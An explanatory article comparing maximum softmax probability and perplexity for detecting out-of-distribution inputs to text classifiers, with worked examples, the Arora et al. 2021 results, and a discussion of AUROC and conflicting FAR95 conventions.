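# Maximum softmax probability versus perplexity for detecting out-of-distribution text

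## What do the two detectors try to do?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Two simple scores for detecting OOD inputs to text classifiers are maximum softmax probability (MSP) and perplexity. MSP is the probability that the classifier gives to its most likely class. Perplexity measures how improbable the input's words are under a language model fitted to the training text. A low MSP or a high perplexity is treated as a sign that the input is OOD.

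Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and puts it behind a text box on its website. One visitor writes about a restaurant, and another asks how to get a refund. The classifier labels both texts positive or negative. This may do no harm for the restaurant review, since people praise restaurants and films in much the same words. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the central head-to-head comparison of MSP and perplexity, trained a classifier on IMDB film reviews. It correctly labelled 95.5% of IMDB test reviews and 95.4% of Yelp reviews, which cover many kinds of businesses. But neither label fits the refund question, so whatever the classifier returns is wrong.

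### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the two kinds of model

Most developers build such a classifier from a pretrained network, which has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of unlabelled text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. They then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for the task, here film reviews labelled positive or negative.

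The last layer of a text classifier uses the softmax function to turn internal scores, called logits, into probabilities over a fixed list of classes. These probabilities always sum to one, however strange the input. A language model used for perplexity instead gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole text.

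Arora and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models from 2019, RoBERTa as the classifier, with three passes over the labelled ID data, and GPT-2 as the language model, with one pass over the text. Their main comparison used versions of similar size (110 million and 117 million parameters) so that a difference between the scores would not simply reflect a bigger network.

Pretraining complicates the meaning of "in-distribution". A network's pretraining text very probably includes thousands of restaurant reviews, so in one sense such a review is in-distribution for the film classifier. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term should be reconsidered now that the field has moved to fine-tuning base models, and it treats the fine-tuning dataset as ID. The comparisons of MSP with perplexity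 follow the same convention. Whether a text is OOD then depends on the fine-tuning dataset, so the same restaurant review is OOD for a model fine-tuned on IMDB but ID for one fine-tuned on Yelp.

### A score, a threshold and a decision

A developer has a training set of texts *x* with labels *y*, sampled from a distribution *p(x, y)*. The detector has to decide whether a new text comes from the same distribution. It computes a score *s(x)* for the text and compares it with a threshold the developer fixed beforehand. A text on the wrong side of the threshold counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). The system can then answer as usual, abstain, ask the user for more information or pass the text to a human.

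Classifiers that can abstain are much older than the term "out-of-distribution detection", and the older literature calls this ability the "reject option". *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A film review that admires the acting and loathes the script is ambiguous. It may be close to the boundary between positive and negative, but it is still an ordinary film review and therefore ID. The refund question is novel because nothing like it occurred in training. An OOD detector should flag the refund question and let the mixed review through, even though a cautious company might want a human to look at both.

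A low MSP only means that the classifier has spread its probability over several labels, so MSP alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous ID input from an OOD one. This problem is central to the case Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make against all classifier-based detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that uncertainty about which ID label applies differs from uncertainty about where the input came from. Some ID inputs are inherently ambiguous, and some OOD inputs get a confident wrong label. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently misclassify an aeroplane because the image happens to contain a feature that separates cats from dogs. Their experiments use images, but the argument does not depend on the type of input.

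Low density also doesn't guarantee that a text is OOD. Li and colleagues also distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection, which looks for inputs that differ markedly from the rest of the data. An outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution. For example, a film review in rhyming couplets would be improbable under almost any language model fitted to IMDB, but someone could have posted it there.

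Text classifiers can easily make confident errors. *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) describes a phone without a Bluetooth module whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". The assistant cannot carry out the request, so the input is OOD. But "Turn on ... please" is common in the requests it does support, so the classifier may well give one of those a high probability.

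Newer classifiers still assign high confidence to unfamiliar text. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests a classifier, fine-tuned to separate machine-written from human-written text, on domains held out of training. On 10,000 texts from ten such domains, 99.4% of the predicted probabilities were at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, which for two classes means an MSP of at least 0.95. A threshold such as "flag everything below 90%" would therefore miss almost all of these texts. MSP could still work as a detector if ID texts score even closer to 1. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, reports that today's very large pretrained models generalise impressively but are still limited by their training data, and that unfamiliar inputs can still lead to overconfident mistakes.

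Zheng and colleagues explain why collecting OOD texts and training a classifier to recognise them seldom works in practice. Suitable examples are expensive to gather, and users keep inventing new ones. Any sample the developer collects will cover only a small part of what could arrive, and adding many irrelevant examples unbalances the training data. The standard problem therefore assumes no OOD examples in training. Without them, a detector has to rely on a built-in guess about how unfamiliar texts will differ from familiar ones, and MSP and perplexity rely on different guesses.

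### Background shift and semantic shift

To describe how texts differ, Arora and colleagues divide their features into semantic and background features. Semantic features help to determine the label. In a sentiment task, these are words such as "best" and "beautifully". Background features have the same distribution whatever the label is. At least in a sentiment task, these include genre, topic and style. For example, containing the word "film" doesn't make a review more likely to be positive.

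A background shift is a change in the background features. In the 2021 paper's example, a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews receives book reviews from GoodReads. The phrases that signal approval stay roughly the same, but "book" replaces "movie". The restaurant review is another example, as is a move from news articles to tweets. Other papers call background shift non-semantic shift or, especially in work on images, covariate shift.

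A semantic shift is a change in the features that determine the label. It typically occurs when an input belongs to a class that was absent from training. Arora and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system for booking flights that receives a request for meal vouchers. The request may resemble the system's usual inputs in tone and vocabulary, but none of the system's labels is correct. Arora and colleagues also count unanswerable questions in question answering as a semantic shift.

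Real inputs often combine semantic and background shifts, as the 2021 paper acknowledges, and it classifies each dataset pair by the more prominent one. For simplicity, it also assumes that semantic and background features are separate and statistically independent. But a word like "delicious" carries both kinds of information, since it expresses praise and strongly suggests that the subject is food.

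The refund question is a more extreme case of the mixture, because its subject is unfamiliar and no label is valid. It is close to the cross-task setting described in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023), where, for instance, a sentiment model receives news stories meant for a topic classifier. Arora and colleagues exclude such task shifts, reasoning that users generally know what a system is for. That is reasonable for a tool inside a company, but less so for an open text box on a public website.

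Researchers disagree about whether both kinds of shift should count as OOD. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) defines the task as detecting only semantic shift, so an input is OOD when its true label is not among the training labels. By that definition, the restaurant review is not OOD, and flagging it is a false alarm.

When a classifier copes well with a new domain, as the IMDB classifier did with Yelp, rejecting the new texts throws away good answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model to the domain may then be better. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy tends to fall significantly under background shift, and that a conservative system in a safety-critical setting should reject such texts. The 2021 results also give them some support. A classifier trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 90.1% on its own test data but 77.9%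 on MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from other genres. The right policy therefore depends on the task, and a developer has to choose one before a comparison of detectors can be very informative.

### Where the scores come from, and what each one needs

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the rule behind MSP to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule rejects any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold, and in theory it gives the best possible trade-off between errors and rejections. Raising the threshold reduces mistakes among the accepted inputs but rejects more inputs. The optimality result assumes that the class probabilities are correct and that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so it doesn't cover out-of-distribution inputs such as refund questions.

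*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016; published at ICLR 2017) turned maximum softmax probability into a baseline for modern networks. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and showed that a classifier could detect out-of-distribution inputs without any model of the inputs themselves.

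One of its experiments closely resembles the film-review case. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB reviews, holding back 5,000 of the 25,000 to decide when to stop training, and used customer reviews of products as OOD texts. When one IMDB review and one product review were picked at random, the IMDB review had the higher maximum probability about 95% of the time. The classifier was a linear model on averaged word vectors, far simpler than a fine-tuned RoBERTa, so one should not expect the same figure for RoBERTa. MSP is still the standard baseline. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes it as perhaps the best-known approach and says that OOD detection designed for natural language is still underexplored.

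Perplexity comes from a different line of work, on density estimation, in which a probability distribution is fitted to the training inputs and any input in a low-density region is flagged. The usual reference is Bishop (1994), who treated novel inputs as an important source of errors in neural networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Zhang and colleagues credit him with suggesting that a generative model of the ID data could supply the score. Smyth (1992), in *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis*, had already used ideas from density estimation to reject unseen classes of fault in a NASA application. For text, the density estimator is a language model.

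Because of their different origins, the two detectors have different requirements. MSP needs labeled ID texts and a classifier trained on them. Anyone who has deployed a classifier already has both, and the score requires no extra computation. Perplexity needs no labels, only ID text and a language model fitted to it. Zhang and colleagues call detection with ID labels "supervised" and detection without them "unsupervised"; neither term implies access to OOD examples. Clean ID text can be hard to get. Raw user logs are plentiful but, as Zheng and colleagues point out, they mix ID and OOD inputs, and a language model fitted to them would score refund questions as normal.

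The detectors also differ in where they fit in a system. In Hendrickx and colleagues' terms, MSP makes a dependent rejector, which uses the classifier's output. It can catch ambiguous inputs as well as novel ones, but it is only as good as the classifier's confidence. Perplexity makes a separated rejector, a filter that can run before any classifier. A developer can add this filter to an existing system without changing the rest, but it requires running a second model and has no information about where the classifier tends to go wrong.

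The 2021 paper calls MSP a "calibration method" and perplexity a "density estimation method". The first term can mislead readers, because MSP does not calibrate the classifier. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match its success rate, so that it is right on about 80% of the texts to which it assigns a probability of 80%. MSP uses the softmax output unchanged, and *Igeood* (2022) notes that this output is usually spiky and badly calibrated. Chen and colleagues use the plainer term "confidence-based".

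Detection can succeed without calibration because it only requires in-distribution inputs to score higher than out-of-distribution ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%, even though the images contained no digits. MSP still ranked the real digit above the noise in about 90% of pairs. Perfect calibration would not solve the detection problem either. A calibrated classifier that is right on 95% of out-of-distribution restaurant reviews should be confident about them, so MSP would be unlikely to flag them.

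## How is each score computed?

Both detectors split the input into tokens. The classifier then assigns a probability to each class, while the language model assigns one to each token. Each detector reduces its probabilities to a single score.

### Maximum softmax probability

Suppose that the film-review classifier has three labels: positive, neutral and negative. For each text, its last layer produces three logits, one per label. A logit can be any number, and a higher logit makes its label more likely. The softmax function raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three. MSP is the largest of the resulting probabilities:

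MSP(*x*) = maxₖ [ exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) ]

Here *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k* for the text *x*, and the sum runs over all the classes.

One review might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.598, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 58.316. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the MSP is 0.94. Another text might produce the logits 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Their exponentials are 3.320, 2.718 and 2.226, which add up to 8.264, so the MSP is about 0.40. The classifier labels both texts positive, but a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first and flag the second.

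An MSP of 0.40 is near the minimum for three classes, because the largest of three probabilities can't be less than one third. With two classes the minimum is 0.5, as *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows in its plot of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier's confidence scores. A threshold that suits a classifier with two classes may therefore be useless for one with fifty.

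The exponential makes MSP sensitive to small changes in the logits. In the second example, raising the top logit from 1.2 to 2.2 increases the MSP from 0.40 to 0.65. Hendrycks and Gimpel think this sensitivity often causes confident predictions. They add that softmax is a smooth version of a function that puts all the probability on the largest logit, so its output is rarely uniform, even for unfamiliar inputs.

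Softmax also discards some information. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the logits 14, 11 and 10 give the same MSP as 4, 1 and 0. Taking the maximum then discards how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. This second loss seems to matter little, because when Hendrycks and Gimpel instead scored how far the whole distribution diverges from a uniform one, the detection results correlated highly with those of MSP.

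### Perplexity

GPT-2 is a causal language model, meaning one that reads from left to right. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. To compute perplexity, one takes the probability of the token that actually comes next, repeats this for the whole text, averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential:

PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) ]

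Here *T* is the number of tokens in the input, and *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) is the probability of token *t* given the earlier ones. Output perplexity, which is the perplexity of the text a model generates in reply, is a different quantity.

If the four tokens of the text "The film was dull" have the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, their natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −1.39, with a mean of −1.39. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 4. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has for each token. Here the probabilities correspond to 2, 4, 8 and 4 equally likely choices, whose geometric mean is 4. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and it equals the size of the vocabulary if the model gives every token in the vocabulary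 the same probability.

The total likelihood of the same text is the product of the four probabilities, which is 1/256. If a text of eight tokens has the same four probabilities twice, its total likelihood is 1/256 squared, or 1/65,536, but its perplexity is still 4.

A single surprising token can dominate the perplexity of a short text. If "was" had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.125, the perplexity of the four-token text would rise from 4 to about 13.4. The same change to one token in a 100-token text with the same pattern of probabilities would raise perplexity only to about 4.2. This helps explain why, in *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022), the perplexity of well-written Wikipedia sentences varied very widely among those shorter than 25 tokens and less among longer ones. A detector that receives mostly short queries will therefore have noisier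 scores than one that receives full reviews.

### Which direction means OOD?

A low MSP and a high perplexity both point to OOD, so the same threshold rule can't be used for both scores without changing one of them. Arora and colleagues flag a text when its score falls below the threshold. To make perplexity fit this rule, they leave out the minus sign in front of the average in their equation for it (equation 6). The result is the reciprocal of perplexity, although the paper calls it perplexity, and a low value now points to OOD, as it does for MSP. For "The film was dull", the equation gives 0.25 instead of 4.

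The software for the same experiments, *ood-text-emnlp* (Arora, 2021), uses the opposite convention. It computes ordinary perplexity and negates MSP, so higher scores indicate OOD text for both. Hendrycks and colleagues also use negative MSP as their anomaly score.

The direction of the score doesn't affect how well a detector works, as long as the decision rule matches it. Taking the reciprocal of perplexity or the negative of MSP just reverses the order of the texts. AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, depends only on this order, because it is the probability that a random OOD text gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID text. But a developer who copies the equation from the paper and the rule from the code will flag the most familiar texts as OOD and accept the least familiar ones.

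### The reference set-up

The models and training settings in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* serve as the reference point for comparisons of the two scores:

| | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | RoBERTa-base | GPT-2 small |
| Parameters | 110 million | 117 million |
| Fine-tuning data | ID texts with labels | ID texts without labels |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 3 | 1 |
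| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 16 | 8 |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and the batch size is the number of texts per step. Arora and colleagues also ran some tests with larger versions, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (345 million).

The two networks match in size but differ in other ways. RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 learned to predict the next token. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, notes in its documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* that perplexity is not well defined for fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor. Using two networks was therefore a natural choice in 2021, but some of the difference in results may come from the networks rather than the scores.

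Some details are in the code but not in the equations. GPT-2 needs at least one token of context, so Arora's program leaves the first token of each text out of the average. It does count the special marker that closes each text. For the inference datasets, where each input consists of two sentences, it joins them into one text. The classifier code cuts inputs off at RoBERTa's maximum length, so the end of a very long review doesn't affect MSP, while the perplexity code moves a window along the text and scores all of it.

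To estimate how well any detector could do on their datasets, Arora and colleagues also trained a classifier they call an oracle, which learns from real OOD texts to separate them from ID texts. It is a logistic regression on bag-of-words features, which record the words in a text but not their order. They trained it on 80% of the test data and measured its performance on the remaining 20%. A deployed detector has no such OOD examples, so the oracle is only a reference for judging other detectors.

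The oracle reached an AUROC of at least 99.8% on all six pairs of sentiment datasets, so vocabulary alone is enough to tell these datasets apart. When MSP or perplexity does poorly on one of these pairs, it is missing differences that are present in the text. But another score can still beat the oracle. On one pair of news datasets, MSP reached an AUROC of 78.9% without seeing any OOD text, while the oracle reached 72.0%. A bag-of-words model with limited training data can miss differences that a pretrained network detects.

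### Why perplexity averages over tokens

Every additional token multiplies the total likelihood by a number below 1, so long texts are almost always less likely than short ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example that any model will assign *War and Peace* a much smaller likelihood than *The Little Prince*, however well it predicts Tolstoy's prose. The logarithm of the total likelihood equals −*T* times the logarithm of perplexity, where *T* is the number of tokens. A text can therefore have a low total likelihood because the model predicts its tokens badly, or merely because it is long.

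Arora and colleagues tested total likelihood as a detection score with IMDB as the ID data and SST-2 as the OOD data. Both contain film reviews, but an IMDB review is a full paragraph, while an SST-2 text is one or two sentences. The AUROC was close to 0, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the language model was fitted to IMDB, it assigned nearly every SST-2 text a higher likelihood than nearly every IMDB review. Perplexity from the same model had an AUROC of 96.9%.

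As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose an IMDB review has 250 tokens and a perplexity of 20, while an SST-2 sentence has 20 tokens and a perplexity of 100. The review's log-likelihood is then about −749, and the sentence's is about −92. The sentence is much harder to predict token by token, but its total likelihood is far higher because it is shorter, so a detector that flags low likelihood would flag the IMDB review.

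Reversing a score with an AUROC near 0 would bring the AUROC close to 100%, but the reversed score would still depend mainly on length. It would flag short IMDB reviews as OOD and accept sufficiently long texts on any subject. Without the reversal, total likelihood would probably have a high AUROC when the OOD texts are longer than the ID texts, but that result would be just as misleading. Total likelihood is less risky when ID and OOD texts have similar lengths, and later researchers have used it with newer models such as Llama and Mistral.

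Dividing by the number of tokens does not remove every effect of length. The first tokens of a text are hard to predict because the model has little context. These tokens make up a smaller share of a longer text, so its perplexity tends to be lower. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) traces this observation to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and finds the same pattern in the average log-perplexity of sentences. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) divided long answers by language models into 20 sections by position and found that the average log-probability of a token rose steadily from the first section to the last. The size of the effect may differ for text that people type into a classifier.

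*What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives a more extreme example. A short, meaningful sentence in Chinese had a perplexity of 17.21. When the experimenters put a long string of nonsense words in front of it, the perplexity of the whole text fell to 5.85. They also found that, among several datasets, those with longer texts tended to have lower perplexity. This is weaker evidence, since datasets also differ in subject and style.

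The remaining effect can make OOD text easier or harder to detect. When IMDB is ID, the SST-2 sentences get a higher perplexity partly because they are shorter, which makes them easier to detect. When SST-2 is ID, the longer IMDB reviews provide more context, which lowers their perplexity and should make them harder to detect. In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, perplexity did about equally well in both directions, with an AUROC of 97.9% when SST-2 was ID. The effect of context was evidently small compared with the other differences between these two datasets, but it could matter more for datasets that are otherwise similar.

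The 2023 work on edited text corrects for length by comparing each sentence's log-perplexity only with that of reference sentences of the same length. When reference sentences are scarce, it fits a smooth curve across lengths. An OOD detector could do the same with ID texts, in effect using a different threshold for each length.

### What each detector costs to run

The classifier produces MSP when it predicts a label, so only the language model adds computation. With RoBERTa-base as the classifier and GPT-2 small as the language model, adding perplexity should roughly double the computation per text, and the system has to keep both models in memory.

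Arora's perplexity code is much slower than the classifier code, which processes 16 texts at a time by default. The perplexity code gives GPT-2 the first two tokens of a text and scores the second, then gives it the first three and scores the third, and so on. A 300-token review therefore takes 299 forward passes, or runs through the network.

Most of this computation is avoidable. A causal language model makes a prediction at every position in a single pass, so if the text fits into the model's context window, one pass yields the same probabilities as a separate pass for each token. Longer texts need more than one pass, and the limit can be as low as 1,024 tokens, as in the largest version of GPT-2. According to Hugging Face, cutting the text into separate blocks takes the least computation, but the tokens at the start of each block lose their context. Moving the window forward one token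 at a time gives the most accurate result but requires a pass for each token. Moving it in larger steps requires fewer passes but is less accurate.

These choices change the score noticeably. Hugging Face ran the large version of GPT-2 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles and got a perplexity of 19.44 with separate blocks, but 16.44 with overlapping windows that moved forward 512 tokens at a time. If a developer sets a threshold with one method and then switches to the other, the detector will flag more or fewer texts than before.

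### Perplexities from different tokenizers

*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) notes that perplexity is generally not comparable across models, because the number of tokens *T* depends on how each model's tokenizer splits the text. Suppose two models give the same text a total likelihood of 1/256. If one tokenizer splits the text into four tokens, the perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into eight, the perplexity is 2, although neither model predicts the text better.

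One common remedy is to divide the total log-likelihood by the number of characters or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that bits per byte, the most popular of these measures, isn't neutral either. They consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such models have learned nothing, so a fair measure should rate them all equally. Bits per byte is tokens per byte multiplied by bits per token. A larger vocabulary reduces the first factor and increases the second, but the changes don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian.

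A detector uses the same tokenizer for every input, so these objections don't prevent it from ranking texts. But because of them, a threshold chosen for GPT-2 is meaningless for a model with another tokenizer, and a lower perplexity on the ID data doesn't by itself identify the better detector. Using bits per byte would not solve the threshold problem, and it could change how the same model ranks texts, because some texts have more bytes per token than others.

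## What do AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% recall measure?

MSP can't exceed 1, while perplexity can run into the thousands, so researchers can't compare the two detectors by using the same threshold for both. Instead, they compute both scores on a test set of texts labeled ID or OOD and measure how well each score separates the two groups, usually with AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95).

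### AUROC

At any threshold, a detector has a recall, which is the share of OOD texts it flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of ID texts it flags. Loosening the threshold never lowers either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to 100% recall before the first false alarm. A detector that guesses at random flags equal shares of both groups, so its curve is the diagonal.

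AUROC is the area under the ROC curve. On a test set, it equals the share of OOD–ID pairs that the detector ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a test set has 20 ID texts and 20 OOD texts, which makes 400 pairs. Two imaginary detectors rank the 40 texts as follows:

| Position in the ranking | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Most OOD-like | 18 OOD texts | 4 ID texts |
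| Middle | 20 ID texts | 20 OOD texts |
| Least OOD-like | 2 OOD texts | 16 ID texts |

Detector A ranks 18 OOD texts above all 20 ID texts, so it gets 360 pairs right and has an AUROC of 0.90. Detector B ranks each of the 20 OOD texts above 16 of the ID texts, so it gets 320 pairs right and has an AUROC of 0.80.

### The false alarm rate at 95% recall

FAR95 is the share of ID texts that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD texts. It corresponds to a single point on the ROC curve, and lower values are better.

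In the example, 95% recall means catching 19 OOD texts. Detector A catches 18 with no false alarms, but it ranks the nineteenth below every ID text. Catching that one means flagging all 20 ID texts as well, so the FAR95 is 100%. Detector B flags its four misplaced ID texts and then catches all the OOD texts, so its FAR95 is 20%.

A is therefore better by AUROC and B by FAR95. Which one a developer should prefer depends on how much harm a missed OOD text would do. A is ideal if missing one in ten is acceptable, because it catches the other nine with no false alarms, but it is useless if nearly all of them have to be caught.

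A detector that guesses has a FAR95 of 95%, because it has to flag 95% of all texts to catch 95% of the OOD ones. A FAR95 of 93% is therefore barely better than guessing. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In one test in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, the ID texts came from travel writing and the OOD texts from telephone conversations. Perplexity had an AUROC of 92.7% but flagged 30.3% of the ID texts at 95% recall. With IMDB film reviews as ID and Yelp reviews as OOD, its AUROC was 77.9% and its FAR95 was 70.2%.

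FAR95 is demanding because it depends heavily on the OOD texts that are hardest to detect. Suppose a detector ranks 90% of the OOD texts above every ID text but cannot tell the other 10% from ID texts. Its AUROC is 95%. To reach 95% recall, it must flag half of the remaining OOD texts, which means also flagging half of the ID texts, so its FAR95 is 50%. A few ID texts mislabelled as OOD in a test set can raise FAR95 in the same way.

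### Two conventions under one name

Some papers swap the roles of ID and OOD when they compute FAR95. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID texts, and report the share of OOD texts it wrongly accepts. The swap reverses the result of the example. To accept 19 of the 20 ID texts, detector A also has to accept the two OOD texts at the bottom of its ranking, so it scores 10%. Detector B has only 16 ID texts at the bottom and has to accept all 20 OOD texts before it reaches the next ID text, so it scores 100%.

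AUROC doesn't have this problem, since the pairs are the same whichever group comes first.

Arora and colleagues fix the recall of OOD texts at 95%, as Hendrycks and colleagues did a year earlier, while Chen and colleagues fix the recall of ID texts. All three papers call the result FAR95, so a reader who compares their tables may be comparing different quantities.

The film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDB appear both in the 2021 paper and in the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, and some of the results are far apart (all figures are percentages):

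| Score | ID data | OOD data | Measure | Arora and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | SST-2 | IMDB | FAR95 | 8.6 | 64.65 |
| Perplexity | SST-2 | IMDB | AUROC | 97.9 | 79.65 |
| Perplexity | IMDB | SST-2 | FAR95 | 17.0 | 7.25 |
| Perplexity | IMDB | SST-2 | AUROC | 96.9 | 98.51 |
| MSP | SST-2 | IMDB | FAR95 | 76.5 | 90.50 |
| MSP | SST-2 | IMDB | AUROC | 66.2 | 67.92 |

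The difference in convention probably explains part of this. The SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and the IMDB reviews 230, and shorter texts have noisier perplexities. The SST-2 scores should therefore be widely spread and the IMDB scores bunched together, and the two conventions give very different results for such a pair.

A made-up example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity follows a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for the ID texts and 0.3 for the OOD texts, and the AUROC is 90%. A threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts is just below the narrow range where most of their scores fall, and about 20% of the ID texts are above it. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID texts is above most of the OOD scores, so the same detector accepts about 85% of the OOD texts.

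The perplexity results fit this pattern. When the widely spread SST-2 is ID, fixing OOD recall should give the lower FAR95, and the 2021 figure is lower (8.6% against 64.65% in 2023). When SST-2 is OOD, fixing ID recall should give the lower FAR95, and the 2023 figure is lower (7.25% against 17.0% in 2021).

But the convention can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROCs for SST-2 as ID also differ, by 18 percentage points. Scores with the 2021 AUROC of 97.9% can't produce the 2023 FAR95 of 64.65% under either convention. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of the ID texts and a share *f* of the OOD texts. Every ID text it flags looks more OOD-like than every OOD text it accepts, so at least 0.05 × *f* of all ID–OOD pairs are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 97.9% leaves only 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order, so *f* can be at most 0.021/0.05, or 42%. The same limit applies if one fixes OOD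 recall instead.

The perplexities must therefore have differed between the two experiments. Both teams fine-tuned GPT-2 small, and Chen and colleagues write that they followed the 2021 implementation. They trained on 6,920 SST-2 reviews and averaged their results over five random seeds. A different version or split of the dataset, or a different amount of fine-tuning, could change the scores, but we can't tell from the published numbers which was responsible.

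MSP offers a cleaner comparison. With SST-2 as ID, the two AUROCs are less than two points apart, while the FAR95s are 14 points apart. A difference in convention could easily produce this gap, but so could two classifiers that make different mistakes and happen to have similar AUROCs. Only recomputing FAR95 under both conventions from the same scores would show which explanation is correct.

### When the two measures disagree on real data

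In the experiments by Arora and colleagues, the detector with the better AUROC nearly always has the better FAR95 too. The exception is DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by category, in which the OOD texts come from categories left out of the classifier's training data. There, MSP has the better AUROC, at 88.8% against 75.4% for perplexity, but perplexity has the better (lower) FAR95, at 78.3% against 86.3%.

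The paper suggests that the disagreement may arise because AUROC accumulates over the whole curve while FAR95 measures one point. At 95% recall, MSP misses 5% of the OOD entries and flags 86.3% of the ID entries. Every pair of a missed OOD entry and a flagged ID entry is in the wrong order, and these pairs make up 4.3% of all OOD-ID pairs. MSP gets 11.2% of all pairs wrong, so at least 38% of its errors come from the 5% of OOD entries about which the classifier was most confident. MSP behaves much like detector A here, ranking texts well overall but placing a small group of OOD texts among the most familiar ID texts.

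This doesn't make perplexity the better choice for DBPedia. Both detectors flag more than three quarters of the ID entries at 95% recall, so neither is practical at that threshold. By comparison, the oracle, which learned from real OOD entries, had a FAR95 of 1.3%. For a developer who can accept a lower recall, the AUROCs are probably the better guide, although the full ROC curves would be better still.

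One result from Chen and colleagues looks more like detector B. They fitted a language model to Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, and used tweets as the OOD texts. Perplexity had an AUROC of 84.36% but a FAR95 of 96.79%, slightly worse than guessing. Because they fix ID recall, about 5% of the Wikipedia comments must have had a higher perplexity than almost 97% of the tweets. These few very strange comments were enough to make the FAR95 very poor, but they would have added at most about five points to the false alarm rate if Chen and colleagues had fixed OOD recall instead.

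A paper should at least report both AUROC and FAR95, and state which group's recall FAR95 fixes at 95%. When the two measures conflict, the ranking has an unusual shape that neither number describes adequately.

### AUROC below 50%

An AUROC far below 50% means that the score separates ID from OOD examples but ranks them in the wrong order, as total likelihood did with IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD.

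When Chen and colleagues used tweets as ID and the Wikipedia comments as OOD, perplexity had an AUROC of 34.61%. In about two thirds of pairs, the language model assigned lower perplexity to the Wikipedia comment than to the tweet, even though it had been fine-tuned on tweets. The FAR95 was 94.53%, almost exactly what guessing would give, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that perplexity could not tell the groups apart. Arora and colleagues found AUROCs as low as 4.5% for some specially altered sentences.

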